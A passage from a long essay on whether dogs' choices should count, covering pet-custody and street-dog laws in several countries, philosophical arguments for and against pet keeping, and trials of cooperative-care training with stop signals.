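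Where the laws mention bonds, they mainly concern people's feelings for the animal. Australia's rule refers to a person's attachment to the animal, which could include a child's love for a dog that avoids her. British Columbia's wording is a little more open, because a relationship with a child has two sides. In all five places, a judge could also consider a dog's attachment to one spouse as part of the dog's welfare or care, or as another relevant circumstance. The attachment would then count because losing it would hurt the dog, much as liberty counts for Cochrane because of what it brings.

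Spain goes furthest in weakening the link between ownership and where a dog lives. Law 17/2021 changed the Civil Code to describe animals as sentient living beings, and property rules now apply to them only where compatible with their nature and protection. A judge may entrust a dog to one or both spouses regardless of who owns it, and can arrange for the other to spend time with it. The law also protects a household's relationship with its dog from outsiders by barring creditors from seizing a pet to recover a debt, though an owner can still sell the dog.

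British Columbia's courts can give a pet to only one spouse, although a couple may agree to share. In April 2025, Justice Giltrow left a dog named Toba with the wife as the person best suited to care for it, but emphasised that pets were still personal property. The Canadian press reported this as the first award under the new rules.

None of these texts requires a judge to find out what the dog would choose. A judge might still learn something about this from the dog's behaviour, as Crisp did, but would be using that behaviour to assess welfare or care.

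### Letting the dog pick

*Flo, FI v DO and the Future* is by a barrister who co-owns a Cavalier King Charles spaniel called Flo. After seeing a draft of the article, the other owner suggested settling any dispute by putting Flo in the middle of a room, with one owner on either side, and letting her choose. The barrister admits that Flo would probably choose the other owner.

It was a joke, but a court could try it, and the experiments on dogs' preferences suggest that it would work badly. Flo might favour one side of the room or, if she was at home, walk over out of curiosity to the person she saw less often. Someone who had just spent ten minutes playing with her, or who had sausage in a pocket, would have an advantage.

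A fairer test would take weeks, with Flo living with each person in turn. At every handover, they could open both front doors, or both car doors, and keep quiet. An observer who didn't know what either person hoped for could record where she went and whether she settled there. If she repeatedly chose one home, even when she had just been staying there, her choice would probably reflect a stable preference.

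A judge could then give that preference some weight without letting it decide the case. Flo can't know that one of her owners is about to take a job with twelve-hour shifts, or has started to forget her medicine. She might also prefer whoever gives her more cheese. These are good reasons to check her choice against what is likely to happen to her, but not to ignore it. Courts already hear from two people who both want the dog and may overestimate how well they know what it wants.

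Even a good test would give Flo few options. She might most like living with both people together, which their separation has already ruled out.

### Turkey's change of course

The law may determine whether a dog without an owner can live outdoors. Turkey used to require municipalities to catch street dogs, neuter and vaccinate them, and return them to where they had lived, which let Boji go back to riding trains.

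In the summer of 2024, Turkey's parliament replaced its earlier rules on street dogs with Law No. 7527. Municipalities must now take street dogs to shelters and keep them there until they are adopted. The law allows officials to kill dogs in some circumstances, including when a dog endangers people or animals, has bad behavior that can't be controlled, or has an incurable disease. Municipalities have until the end of 2028 to build enough shelters. The main opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law, but the court refused in May 2025.

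The old system protected a neutered dog's freedom of movement, along with any routines and friendships it had formed on its street. Under the new system, a dog has these only if an adopter happens to provide them. Supporters of the new system can correctly answer that dogs injure people and that life on the street is often short. But the duty to collect dogs also covers those that have never threatened anyone, so the danger each dog presents can't fully justify it.

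### India's orders since August 2025

India's Supreme Court took the opposite approach, then partly reversed itself. In July 2025 it took up the issue of stray dogs on its own initiative after a newspaper reported that a six-year-old girl had died of rabies. On 11 August, two judges ordered officials to move all strays in the Delhi area to shelters and never release them. Harvard Law School's *India's Supreme Court Tackles Issue of Stray Dogs* gives an estimate of around a million dogs, for which the authorities had to create shelters "immediately".

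Eleven days later, three other judges of the Supreme Court of India suspended the ban on release. In their order, *In Re* (2025), they told municipalities to sterilise, deworm and vaccinate the dogs and return them to the same area. They made exceptions for dogs that had or might have rabies and for dogs that behaved aggressively. They also extended the case to the whole country.

Returning a dog to its own area protects its ability to choose as well as its welfare. The dog goes back to the streets, dogs and people it knows, and can again decide where to spend the afternoon. The judges did not present this as a right of the dog's, but the rule has a similar effect while it lasts.

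The same order banned people from feeding dogs on the street except in designated places. Since roaming dogs gather near the people who feed them, the ban could change where dogs live even if nobody catches them. A dog that has long slept outside one tea stall may have to go elsewhere to eat, and the stallholder could face legal action for feeding it there.

On 7 November 2025 the court made a stricter rule for schools, hospitals, sports complexes, bus stands and railway stations. Municipal staff must remove every stray dog from these places, sterilise and vaccinate it, and take it to a shelter. They may not return it to where they found it. A dog with Boji's habits would lose access to the stations, even if it had never bitten a passenger.

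The Supreme Court of India confirmed this rule in its May 2026 judgment, *In Re* (2026), and blamed the problem on poor sterilisation programmes, food waste, badly secured premises and a lack of public awareness. According to LiveLaw's *Dogs Don't Have Absolute Right To Occupy Institutional Premises* (2026), the court also held that dogs in such places are not "street dogs" or "community dogs" under the national rules on animal birth control, so the usual practice of releasing dogs where officials caught them does not apply.

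The judges were mainly protecting people. Supreme Court Observer's *Balancing Public Safety and Animal Welfare* (2026) summarises their view that the state's constitutional duty to protect human life takes priority over ordinary animal welfare rules. Court Book's *Supreme Court Upholds Stray Dog Removal Order, Allows Euthanasia of Dangerous Dogs* (2026) reports that the judgment also allows officials to kill rabid or dangerously aggressive dogs under strict conditions and requires at least one sterilisation centre in every district.

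Campaigners objected that this would break up relationships that worked. The Pioneer's *Animal rights groups' protest on June 13 against SC order* (2026) quotes Anu Pandey, a professor at the University of Delhi, as saying that students often feed, vaccinate and help sterilise the dogs on their campuses. A vaccinated dog that the campus knows is probably less dangerous than an unknown one, and a court could have allowed for that. But the judges had reason to want a simple rule, because a hospital can't easily assess each dog that wanders in and patients can't easily escape an attack.

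By autumn 2026, officials were still supposed to return dogs they caught on ordinary streets, unless the dogs were rabid or aggressive, but not dogs they caught in schools or stations. High courts were checking whether the authorities obeyed. In September, the Jharkhand High Court reviewed that state's account of what it had done (*Unknown vs The State Of Jharkhand And Others*, 2026). In October, Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions* that Delhi's high court had said the public was suffering because officials apparently were not implementing the Supreme Court's directions strictly.

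Adoption is the one other way off the street. Under the August 2025 order, an animal lover can apply to adopt a particular dog, and must then make sure that it does not return to the streets. The dog may gain regular meals and a bed, and many dogs would probably stay for those. But the order doesn't provide for a trial visit, and the new owner's legal duty applies even if the dog scratches at the gate to go back to its tea stall.

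## Philosophical arguments about whether ownership undermines a dog's choices

A family that adopts an Indian street dog controls whether it can go out. Healey and Pepper think nobody has given a good reason for people to have this kind of power over animals. They argue that the practice of keeping pets is illegitimate, however kind the owners are, and that people have a strong moral reason to end it. Philosophers call this position abolitionism.

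### The demand for a justification

The argument concerns owners' power to direct their dogs. Owners use force, such as a lead or a closed door, and training, which makes force unnecessary. The state also has power over dogs, but exercises it through people, who understand its rules and enforce them on the dog.

Healey and Pepper begin with the liberal political principle that nobody naturally has authority over anyone else, so people who control others owe them a justification. Among adults, a common justification is that the people being controlled agreed to it and can leave. An employee who dislikes taking orders, for example, can resign. But dogs rarely choose to be pets or pick the people they live with, and most can't leave.

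Healey and Pepper point out that power over young children or people with dementia can be illegitimate, which counts against the objection that only rational beings are owed a justification. A care home that locked residents in their rooms at six so that staff could go home early would be doing wrong, even if no resident could follow an argument about it.

They criticize the institution of pet-keeping, meaning the laws and customs that make some animals pets and put people in charge of them, so one example of a happy dog doesn't refute their argument. They consider the institution legitimate only if the animals under it have no unanswered moral complaint.

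### Why an owner's own reasons do not count

One complaint is that people keep pets for their own sake, when a dog has its own life to lead and isn't simply available for someone else's projects. From this Healey and Pepper derive the Subject-Focused Constraint, the principle that only the interests of those subject to power can justify that power over them, however large the power holder's own interests are.

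People generally accept that authority over children must be justified by the children's interests. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift think that parents also have a weighty interest in raising a child, but that their authority has to rest on the child's interest in having such a relationship. By the same reasoning, an owner may enjoy a dog's company, but neither the wish for company nor the hope that the dog will teach the children about love and death can justify the owner's power over it.

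The obvious justification for owners' power over dogs is that dogs need looking after. A spaniel turned out of the house might starve or be hit by a car. Healey and Pepper answer with a second rule, the Source Constraint. Under this rule, even when someone has to take charge to solve a problem for those under their power, that power is not legitimate if the person holding it is culpably responsible for the problem.

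In one example, Anna pushes a child into a pond. Three bystanders can save the child, but only by cooperating in a complicated way that only Anna knows how to direct. She planned this because she craves the feeling of giving orders. The bystanders have a duty to obey her, since the child will drown otherwise. But Anna can't claim that her power over them is legitimate, because she created the emergency that made it necessary.

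Healey and Pepper see pet keeping in a similar way. Owners do have to feed their dogs and keep them off the road, just as Anna has to direct the rescue. But people bred dogs to be docile and dependent, and still do, so they can't use that dependence to justify pet keeping.

No living owner domesticated the dog. Healey and Pepper compare today's owners with British and American men of the early nineteenth century, who inherited their power over women. Those men did not create the arrangement, but they shared responsibility for keeping it going.

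### Where the pond example is weak

Anna resembles a breeder, or someone who orders a puppy from one, more than someone who takes in a shelter dog. The shelter dog already needs help, and its rescuer didn't put it in that position. Pepper and Healey put their case to general readers in *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership*, and their argument doesn't condemn rescue. A reader who rescues abused animals and sees them flourish nevertheless dismissed it in March 2026 as "the same old tired arguments". In *Pets and Power*, Healey (2025) told another reader that rescued pets are often a different case, and that giving an existing animal the best life possible takes some use of power, but he thinks people can't justify "replicating the practice".

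The Source Constraint also applies only when someone has acted culpably. Everyone agrees that pushing a child into a pond is wrong, whatever Anna does next. But whether breeding a puppy is wrong is the question in dispute, so Healey and Pepper need an independent reason to think it is wrong before the rule can apply.

Another difference is that the child was safe before Anna arrived, whereas the puppy did not exist until someone bred it. A consequentialist, who judges practices by their results, could argue that the power that makes a dog's life possible is justified if that life is good overall and the best one realistically open to the dog. Saying that a happy dog should never have been born would be an odd way to defend its rights.

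But creating a being can be wrong even if its life is worth living. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only to sell it to a slaveholder. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not otherwise exist, yet most people think the couple do wrong. Healey and Pepper can argue that breeding dogs is wrong for the same reason, but only if a pet's position is wrong in itself, as a slave's is. Anyone who agrees with Cochrane that a well-treated pet lacks nothing will reject the comparison.

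### The comparison with children

The Source Constraint seems to imply that parents act wrongly too. People who have a baby deliberately create someone helpless, then claim authority over the baby because it is helpless.

Healey and Pepper note that parental power can itself be illegitimate, so comparing pet owners to parents doesn't automatically justify the owners' power. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, for instance, thinks every child should have lasting relationships with carers other than its parents, so that parents don't have a "monopoly of care".

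One difference between raising children and keeping dogs is that people usually assume adults may have children, and once there are children, somebody has to have authority over them. The arguments that adults may have children appeal to considerations such as procreative rights and control over one's own body, which don't apply to breeding dogs. Healey and Pepper therefore compare pet keeping with a world without pets, in which nobody would need power over them.

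The other reply is that parents and owners hold power for different purposes. Parents are supposed to raise a child to manage without them, and people object when parents try to keep a child dependent, but owners generally expect to control a dog for life.

This second reply counts against many owners but not every possible one. Some children will never be independent, and their parents' authority remains legitimate after the children grow up. People expect those parents to help their children do as much as they can for themselves. An owner could do the same for a dog, for instance by teaching it to come when called so that it can run loose.

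A deeper problem with the first reply is that procreative rights protect the interests of would-be parents, who will hold the power. Healey writes that nobody can appeal to an interest in having children to help justify having pets, which suggests that this interest does help to justify having children. If so, he and Pepper need to explain why an interest in living with dogs can't help to justify having them. They could say it is much weaker, but the Subject-Focused Constraint excludes the power holder's interests, however strong. They could also accept that parents face the same problem, since Healey and Pepper neither defend nor deny that people may have children.

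### Dependence and the risk of harm

Healey and Pepper also draw on Shiffrin to argue that owners deprive pets of control over their own experience. Their last objection, which does not depend on a theory of autonomy, is that ownership puts pets at risk. An owner can harm a dog by misjudging what it needs, by not caring, or by using it for their own purposes.

They draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin's account, in which such risks become acute when one party has much more power than the other, the weaker party needs something vital from the relationship and can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger party can withhold it at will. A household dog's relationship with whoever feeds it usually meets all of these conditions.

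Pepper adds, in Justice Everywhere's *The Ethics of Keeping Pets*, that pets can't leave, seek help or hold an abusive owner to account. She reports that the RSPCA, a British animal charity, received 1,081,018 calls to its cruelty line in 2021. The danger is real, but the figure doesn't measure how likely an owner is to mistreat a dog, because the calls concerned many kinds of animals and a call is not a confirmed case.

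Risk is the easiest of these complaints to accept and the easiest to reduce without ending dog keeping. Tommy, a dog who lived near Schmidt in Santiago, could probably have eaten and slept elsewhere if the family that fed him had turned cruel. When a dog has several households, no one person controls everything it needs. This doesn't guarantee safety, since a neighbour poisoned Snoopy in Concepción.

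Healey and Pepper doubt that reforms can go far enough, because people want to choose their pets, live with them and have them obey, which requires extensive power over them. They even hold that living with pets means claiming a right to "total control" over the animals' lives. Tommy's family seems to be a counterexample. Healey and Pepper might answer that Tommy was not a pet in their sense, but then ending pet keeping would still leave room for dogs like him. They say they don't object to every relationship between people and animals.

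### Francione's objection to property

The American legal scholar Gary Francione, the best-known abolitionist, argues that animals have a right not to be property, and that respecting this right means ending all human use of them. One of his reasons is that when a court or legislature weighs an animal's interests against its owner's, the animal starts at a disadvantage because it is property. Francione and his co-author Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs and think people should care for the dogs that already exist, but they would not let anyone breed more.

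Healey and Pepper credit Francione's influence, but they object to the power people have over dogs. If a country replaced every dog owner with a legal guardian who had to act in the dog's interests, the property objection would no longer apply, but the guardian would still decide when the dog eats, whom it meets and whether it has puppies.

LSE's *Pets and Dependency* accepts that treating companion animals as property may wrong them even if it causes them no physical harm. It then asks separately whether people may bring them into existence to keep as companions even if nobody owns them. Francione thinks not, because domesticated animals would still depend on humans for everything. He therefore objects to dependence as well as property, and on dependence he is closer to Healey and Pepper than the contrast between them suggests.

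### Dogs as fellow citizens

The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka start from the same history of domestication and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies they live in, and *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014) restates the case. They argue that people took animals out of the wild, bred them to be dependent and brought them into society as a caste of servants. When a society has done this to human beings, as with slavery, it can't put things right by making their descendants leave, and owes them full membership. Donaldson and Kymlicka think dogs are entitled to belong because people made them dependent, while Healey and Pepper think the same fact undermines any claim to rule them.

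Membership would give a dog rights to residence, health care, safe working conditions, retirement if it has worked, and some influence over shared rules. It would also bring duties, such as not biting people or jumping up at them. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that any shared society has to teach its members such restraint, and that its rules should be judged by whether they help everyone flourish. Today the rules mostly serve people. During Hurricane Katrina, for example, officials told New Orleans residents to leave their companion animals behind, and many people refused to go.

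A dog can't vote or argue about rules, so its influence would have to come through dependent agency, which is agency exercised with the help of others who learn to recognize what one wants and act on it. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers developed the idea for people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may be unable to describe the life they want. Their expressions, gestures and sounds can still guide someone who knows them well. A dog that stops at a junction and leans left exercises dependent agency if the person holding the lead notices and goes left.

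Much then depends on the interpreter. Kymlicka and Donaldson discuss Bill and Lou, two oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. When a sanctuary offered them a free home, the college refused, claiming the move would be too stressful.

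Kymlicka and Donaldson call this a self-serving projection, and they seem right. But their interpretation, that Bill was asking to retire with his friend, also goes beyond the evidence. He might have gone back to ploughing if he had been given time to get used to a new partner. Even an interpreter with nothing to gain can misread an animal, so dependent agency requires some way of checking the interpretation against what the animal does next.

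They also address dogs' inability to leave. Few domesticated animals could survive if people simply let them go, but people could give them gradual, safe ways to spend less time with humans. Kymlicka and Donaldson predict that most horses would move further away, while many dogs might seek closer company with a wider range of people, though individual dogs would differ. A dog that could leave but kept coming back would answer one of Healey and Pepper's objections, which an owner cannot do on the dog's behalf.

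### Does a dog have to be a political agent?

Donaldson and Kymlicka extend the theory in a 2025 book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*. As Donaldson and colleagues summarise it, animals and people would share face-to-face local politics, which the book calls the agora, after the meeting places of ancient Greek cities. Their model is the kind of sanctuary for formerly farmed animals where staff introduce the animals carefully, map which ones spend time together, and respond to what they do, for example by enlarging a pond or adding shelters.

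Some philosophers who agree that dogs are citizens deny that dogs are political agents. Hooley (2018), in *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals*, distinguishes citizenship as membership from citizenship as responsible political agency. Many humans with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens only in the first sense, and Hooley thinks domesticated animals should be too. He also argues that political agency has little bearing on whether an animal's preferences should count in political decisions.

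Donaldson told Meijer, in *Doing Politics with Animals*, that critics of the theory usually require a political agent to intend to change political arrangements. She prefers the theorist Sharon Krause's account of agency as affirming one's existence through concrete action. One of her examples is a troop of olive baboons whose aggressive dominant males died of tuberculosis. The troop then became more peaceful and stayed that way for generations, though presumably no baboon intended to change its political arrangements.

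Krause's definition is so broad that it might include a dog barking at a vacuum cleaner. Hooley's position is simpler and, for household dogs, omits nothing important. Dogs that run in a town's park have a stake in the town's decision about fencing it, whether or not running there counts as political.

Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that people and animals could treat one another as equals in households and small communities. But larger political bodies would still make the laws that govern those communities, and animals would remain unequal because they can't take part in those bodies in any meaningful way. In Turkey, for example, some street dogs had great influence over life on their own street but no influence over parliament's decision to remove them.

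It is also unclear whether a dog's acceptance of its household makes the household's authority over it legitimate. In the interview, Donaldson ties legitimate politics to trust, belonging and willing participation. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, doubts that animals that follow a group's norms have any intentions about its authority, which they would need in order to make it legitimate. He instead asks how humans could come to accept the burdens of sharing a society with animals.

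His doubt is especially serious for dogs, because they form attachments so quickly that they would probably show trust and belonging in almost any tolerable home. Although a dog's willingness is good evidence that its life in a home is bearable, it is poor evidence that anyone had a right to put it there.

### Nussbaum's and Korsgaard's defences

Other philosophers defend living with dogs. In *Justice for Animals* (2022), Martha Nussbaum argues that every animal is entitled, as a matter of justice, to the chance to live the kind of life characteristic of its species. Dogs evolved alongside people, so living with people can be part of a good life for a dog. She thinks the law should stop treating companion animals as property, but she doesn't regard their dependence as degrading, since humans depend on one another too.

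Cochrane's point about the stag applies here, because what is typical of a species may not be good for a particular animal. The history is also weaker support than it seems, because most of the world's dogs live near people without being shut in a house. The dog's characteristic form of life could therefore just as well be Tommy's.

Korsgaard also thinks people can keep companion animals while respecting them as ends in themselves. In an earlier essay, she suggested asking whether an animal would plausibly consent to a form of treatment if it could, and thought that keeping companions in proper conditions might pass this test. The answer depends on the dog's alternatives. Given a choice between a good home and a winter on the street, a dog would probably take the home. Healey and Pepper would liken this to Anna's offer to the child in the pond, since people are responsible for dogs having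 so few other places to live. But that is an objection to how people arranged the world, and dogs still need somewhere to live now.

### Breeding and neutering

If dogs have an interest in controlling their own bodies, it is hard to see how abolitionists can justify neutering them all. Donaldson, Kymlicka and Nussbaum raise this objection. Healey and Pepper leave a full answer to future work, but reply that people who go on living with dogs will always control their breeding too. In Justice Everywhere, Pepper goes further, arguing that owners have a responsibility to stop their pets reproducing if the young would have to live with humans to survive.

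Suppose a country has ten million dogs that each live ten years, so that a million are born every year, and owners neuter half of them. Continuing to keep dogs would require half a million operations a year. Abolition would require five million at once, on the dogs not yet neutered, and none afterwards. The totals would be equal after ten years, and from then on keeping dogs would require more operations.

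However, counting operations can't settle the matter, because the dogs neutered in the first year gain nothing from sparing later dogs the surgery, especially since those later dogs would never exist under abolition. Pepper justifies neutering a dog on the grounds that it prevents the birth of vulnerable puppies, but preventing those births is not obviously in that dog's interest. Her justification is therefore hard to reconcile with a rule that only the interests of those under a power can justify it. She could reply that the puppies would also be under human power, so their interests count, but it is hard to see how preventing puppies from existing protects their interests.

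Deliberate breeding is much easier to object to, because stopping it doesn't require operating on a dog. Even the citizenship theory leaves room for this objection, since only animals that exist have a citizen's rights, and no possible puppy has a right to be born. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want domesticated animals to have ways of leaving human society when they can do so safely, and breeding can take those options away. Many bulldogs can't give birth without surgery and struggle to breathe on a warm day. A society that took their membership seriously would have good reason to stop breeding dogs with such bodies, while giving the living ones excellent health care.

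This argument doesn't apply to all dogs. A healthy mongrel that can find food, raise puppies and keep cool depends on people mainly because of where it lives, which they could change. So someone who accepts dogs as citizens can oppose breeding the most dependent kinds without wanting dogs to die out.

### If people shaped what a dog wants

Breeders and trainers have made many dogs want what owners like to offer, such as company, games of fetch and a place at someone's feet. If a dog chooses these things, it may seem to be only carrying out the breeder's choice.

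The worry that a dog's desires are not its own because people shaped them is mostly mistaken in the case of breeding. A retriever did not choose to love fetching, but a wolf, whose desire to hunt came from natural selection, did not choose its desires either. The retriever also never had different desires for a breeder to override, so its love of fetching is as fully its own as any desire could be.

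The breeder may still have done something wrong. The pig in Franks's example, engineered to want a narrow stall, would really want it, but living in one might leave her unable to do much else. Breeding can also give dogs wants that they can't satisfy in ordinary homes. A collie with a strong urge to herd, living in a flat, has a desire of its own and almost no way to act on it. A dog bred to crave company has the same problem if its owner works all day.

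Training changes what an existing dog wants. Philosophers call a desire that shrinks to fit what is available an "adaptive preference". Jon Elster's standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen used the idea to explain why people living in severe deprivation may say they are satisfied, and why their satisfaction doesn't show that they have enough.

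A dog that has stopped going to the door may, like the fox, have lost interest in what it couldn't have, or it may still want to go out but have learned that nobody opens the door. Its preference has adapted only in the first case. In the second, the obvious remedy is to start opening the door.

Calling wants adaptive can give other people an excuse to ignore them. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued against treating deprived people's preferences as if they were not really theirs. She criticizes only preferences that are bad for the person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change after the person reflected and experienced something better. Pepper takes a similar view of dogs. Replying to a reader in Justice Everywhere, she wrote that people can worry about how animals formed their preferences, but those preferences still affect what people owe the animals.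 Forcing a dog out of a home it loves would add another injustice.

Human upbringing shapes a person's wants at least as thoroughly as ownership shapes a dog's. Parents choose a child's language, food and often religion before the child can object, yet few people conclude that an adult who enjoys the family's cooking is merely obeying. One difference is that the adult, unlike a dog, can question the wants they were raised with and reject their upbringing.

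But a dog can revise its wants without reflecting on its upbringing. Like children too young to examine their values, it can change its mind by trying things. If a dog that has always slept in the kitchen gets the run of the house for a month and still goes back to the kitchen, its preference has survived a fair test. If it moves to the landing, the old preference was probably just a habit.

Wilcox (2022) thinks brainwashing harms an animal by undermining its agency. One way to tell acceptable training from brainwashing is whether it gives the dog more chances to find out what it likes. A dog that learns to come when called gives up chasing some squirrels, but it can now run loose on a moor, where it has far more to choose from. An owner who punishes a dog for every attempt to explore may also make it obedient, but the dog tries less and less and so has fewer chances to learn what it likes.

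Neutering can also change what a dog wants. Castration prevents puppies and usually reduces a male dog's interest in females. Someone who cares only about whether a dog's desires are satisfied may welcome this, since the dog will no longer whine at the door when a neighbour's bitch is in season. But if removing a desire can harm an animal's agency, that is a reason against castration. A vasectomy prevents puppies without removing the desire, though it may leave a dog more frustrated if its owner never lets it near a female. Which operation is right for a particular dog also depends on the medical effects.

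### If nobody owned dogs

Ending legal ownership would change some things immediately. Suppose the law made Ruth, in the invented household from earlier, the guardian of her collie cross, Moss. She could no longer sell him or have him killed because he was inconvenient, and someone could ask a court to replace her if she neglected him. Francione's objection that the law treats dogs as things would no longer apply to Moss.

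Day to day, Moss might not notice the difference. Ruth would still hold the lead, fill the bowl and leave him alone for seven hours, so Healey and Pepper's objection about control would still mostly apply. So would their objection about justification, if Ruth got him because she wanted company. The risk to Moss would fall somewhat because outsiders could step in, but he would still depend on one of them noticing a problem.

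Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory would also still hold if the law made Ruth a guardian instead of an owner, since it never relied on ownership. It would require more of Ruth than guardianship does, because she would have to find out what Moss wants, and a guardian can look after him well without doing that. The problem of shaped wants would not change, because a breeder can produce a dog that craves human company whether the law calls the buyer an owner or a guardian.

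Much of this power also leaves a dog's everyday choices intact. Ruth could stop letting Moss pick the route on Saturdays, but the walk he picked this week would still be his choice. Healey and Pepper's own argument requires something like this, because if dogs had no real wants and choices, an owner would have nothing to thwart. Ruth's power does make it uncertain whether Moss will have the choice again. A second household with a key, a dog flap and a garden he could reach by himself would protect his choices better than giving Ruth a different legal title, though only if he could get there without crossing a busy road.

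## Trials of letting dogs agree or refuse

Ruth can let Moss choose the way on a Saturday walk without touching him, but to clip his nails she has to hold his paw. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, treat this kind of contact as a puzzle. Between adults, consent usually makes the difference between a massage and an assault. If dogs have some right to self-determination, meaning a right to decide certain matters for themselves, but can't consent, when may anyone touch, bathe or confine them?

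One answer would be never, which would mean giving up life with dogs. Both philosophers later argued for ending pet keeping, but here they look for a fair way for people and animals to deal with each other.

### Assent without consent

On their account, a dog has a right to self-determination over a matter if it is competent to decide and its interest in deciding is strong enough to give people a duty not to interfere. Competence depends on the decision. A dog that knows what walks and couches are like is competent to choose between them, but not between two kinds of surgery. Where the right applies, the dog's choice settles the matter, and nobody may overrule it just because something else would be better for the dog.

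The philosopher Mark Rowlands suggests that a dog consents to a walk when it responds excitedly to the offer, and withdraws its consent when it notices the heat outside and sits down. Pepper and Healey accept that the dog knows enough about heat, but they deny that it consents. Consenting means deliberately releasing someone from a duty, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate, and a dog almost certainly has no idea of duties or permission. Wanting something is also different from consenting to it. A patient may want an operation but refuse it for religious reasons, and the surgeon must then respect the refusal.

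They propose assent as a substitute. An animal assents when it willingly goes along with something and shows this in its behaviour. It dissents when it resists, for instance by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. In one of their examples, Karen asks her dog Jay to get into the car. He has been in it before and usually enjoys the ride, so he assents by climbing in. He can also assent to brushing by standing there and letting it happen, because he knows what brushing involves and could leave.

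Assent makes an interaction permissible only if the dog gives it voluntarily and understands enough of what will happen. The dog must have a real chance to refuse, and no one may threaten it with violence or deprivation to get its agreement. The more is at stake for the dog, the clearer the evidence of assent has to be. Standing still may be enough to show that a dog agrees to be petted, but not that it agrees to hard physical work.

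One of their examples fits these conditions badly. They say a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen. If the dog dislikes the kitchen, that looks a lot like agreement under threat. They leave open how much pressure invalidates assent, and this gap is a problem for household dogs because an owner controls nearly everything a dog might lose.

### When a refusal binds

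The paper's main test case is a stray cat named Hubert, whom a man named Dan looks after through a Canadian winter. When Hubert would rather sit in the snow than come in, Dan must leave him there, despite the risk that he gets frostbite or is hit by a car. But if a deadly virus is spreading among street cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have a vet vaccinate him, even if he resists. Pepper and Healey argue that Hubert understands life outdoors but isn't competent to refuse a vaccine, because nobody can explain it to him.

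The two cases may be closer than this suggests. Hubert knows about cold, but he may understand the danger of cars no better than the danger of viruses. If failing to understand a danger removes an animal's authority, Dan could bring him in whenever the traffic was heavy. The test gives a clear answer when a dog doesn't want a cuddle, but a much less clear one when it doesn't want to leave a frozen pond.

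An animal's wishes still matter when it lacks authority. Sorensen, another cat in the paper, needs surgery for a condition that won't kill him, and he is terrified of the vet. His owner may reasonably decide against the operation, because the fear could be worse for him than the discomfort. Pepper and Healey add that getting what he wants may be good for him in itself.

Yeates (2018), in *Why Keep a Dog and Bark Yourself?*, gives a different reason to defer to animals. He thinks people should respect an animal's "volitionality", roughly its own willing and choosing, but only as far as doing so serves its best interests. This is most likely when human judgement is unreliable. Like Schmidt, he points to owners' ignorance of what would suit the animal. Owners may also be biased, know less than the dog about the situation, or overlook the value of choosing itself, including what the dog learns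 from it. What the dog chooses must also be achievable.

Suppose a dog tries to leave a noisy café while its owner wants to finish a conversation. Yeates's view supports leaving, since the owner is biased and can't tell how the noise feels to the dog. Pepper and Healey's view also supports leaving, because a dog can judge whether it likes noise. The two views differ when a competent dog chooses something slightly bad for itself. Pepper and Healey would allow the choice, while Yeates would first ask whether the owner knows better.

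Yeates's approach is closer to how most owners already think, but a biased owner will have trouble noticing the bias. One remedy is for owners to decide in advance which refusals they will always respect. For example, they could agree to stop brushing whenever the dog walks away from the brush.

### How a chin rest works

Cooperative care builds such a rule into training. It teaches an animal to take part in grooming and medical care, and gives it a signal that stops the procedure. According to *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats*, zoos pioneered the method so that vets could do things like take blood from wild animals without sedating them. With a dog, a trainer might use a chin rest:

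1. The trainer rewards the dog for resting its chin on a hand or a folded towel, until it does so readily.
2. While the chin is down, the trainer reaches towards an ear, then rewards the dog.
3. Over many sessions the trainer touches the ear, lifts it and looks inside, moving on only while the dog stays relaxed.
4. If the dog lifts its chin, the trainer stops at once and takes both hands away.
5. The trainer starts again only when the dog puts its chin back.
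6. Other people then practise with the dog in other places, including the clinic.

A dog can lift its chin well before it is frightened enough to struggle or bite. The signal is also easier to read than a stiff posture or a turned head, which owners often miss.

Painful procedures need far more preparation. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* reports practitioners' advice to rehearse such a procedure painlessly at least 100 times for every time it hurts.

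### What the trials found

Many dogs could benefit from less frightening care. Edwards (2022) analysed 26,555 survey responses and found that up to 14% of dogs reportedly show severe or extreme fear when a vet examines them. But the evidence that cooperative care helps is limited. In 2023, *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* found only two trials that trained pets for veterinary visits, and only one of these taught a stop signal.

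Wess, Böhm and Schützinger (2022), in *Effect of cooperative care training on physiological parameters and compliance in dogs*, gave 40 dogs in Vienna two veterinary examinations about 20 weeks apart. In between, 22 of the dogs attended 8 to 12 group classes and practised at home. They learned to stand with both front paws on a mat, which worked like a chin rest. Handling and treats continued while the paws stayed on the mat and stopped when the dog stepped off.

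A thesis of the same name (Wess, 2021) describes the examination. A vet listened to each dog's heart and lungs, looked at its ears, eyes and teeth, felt its belly and took its temperature with a rectal thermometer. The vet didn't know which dogs had trained, so when a dog stepped off the mat, its owner had to ask for a pause.

In *Effect of cooperative care training on dogs' behaviour during a veterinary examination*, Böhm (2020) found that the training had no significant effect on heart rate or on signs of stress such as lip licking and freezing. The trained dogs also became less likely to complete the whole examination at the second visit.

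During the clinic visit, only one of the 22 owners asked the vet to stop when their dog stepped off the mat. The other dogs had spent weeks learning that stepping off ended the handling, but this time it didn't. Some struggled or tried to jump off the table. Böhm suggests that this failure to carry the training over to the clinic may explain why the dogs showed no less stress.

The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether a stop signal helps a dog when people honour it. It is better evidence that owners who have taught the signal may not act on it in front of a vet. They may have felt awkward about interrupting, or been watching the vet instead of the mat.

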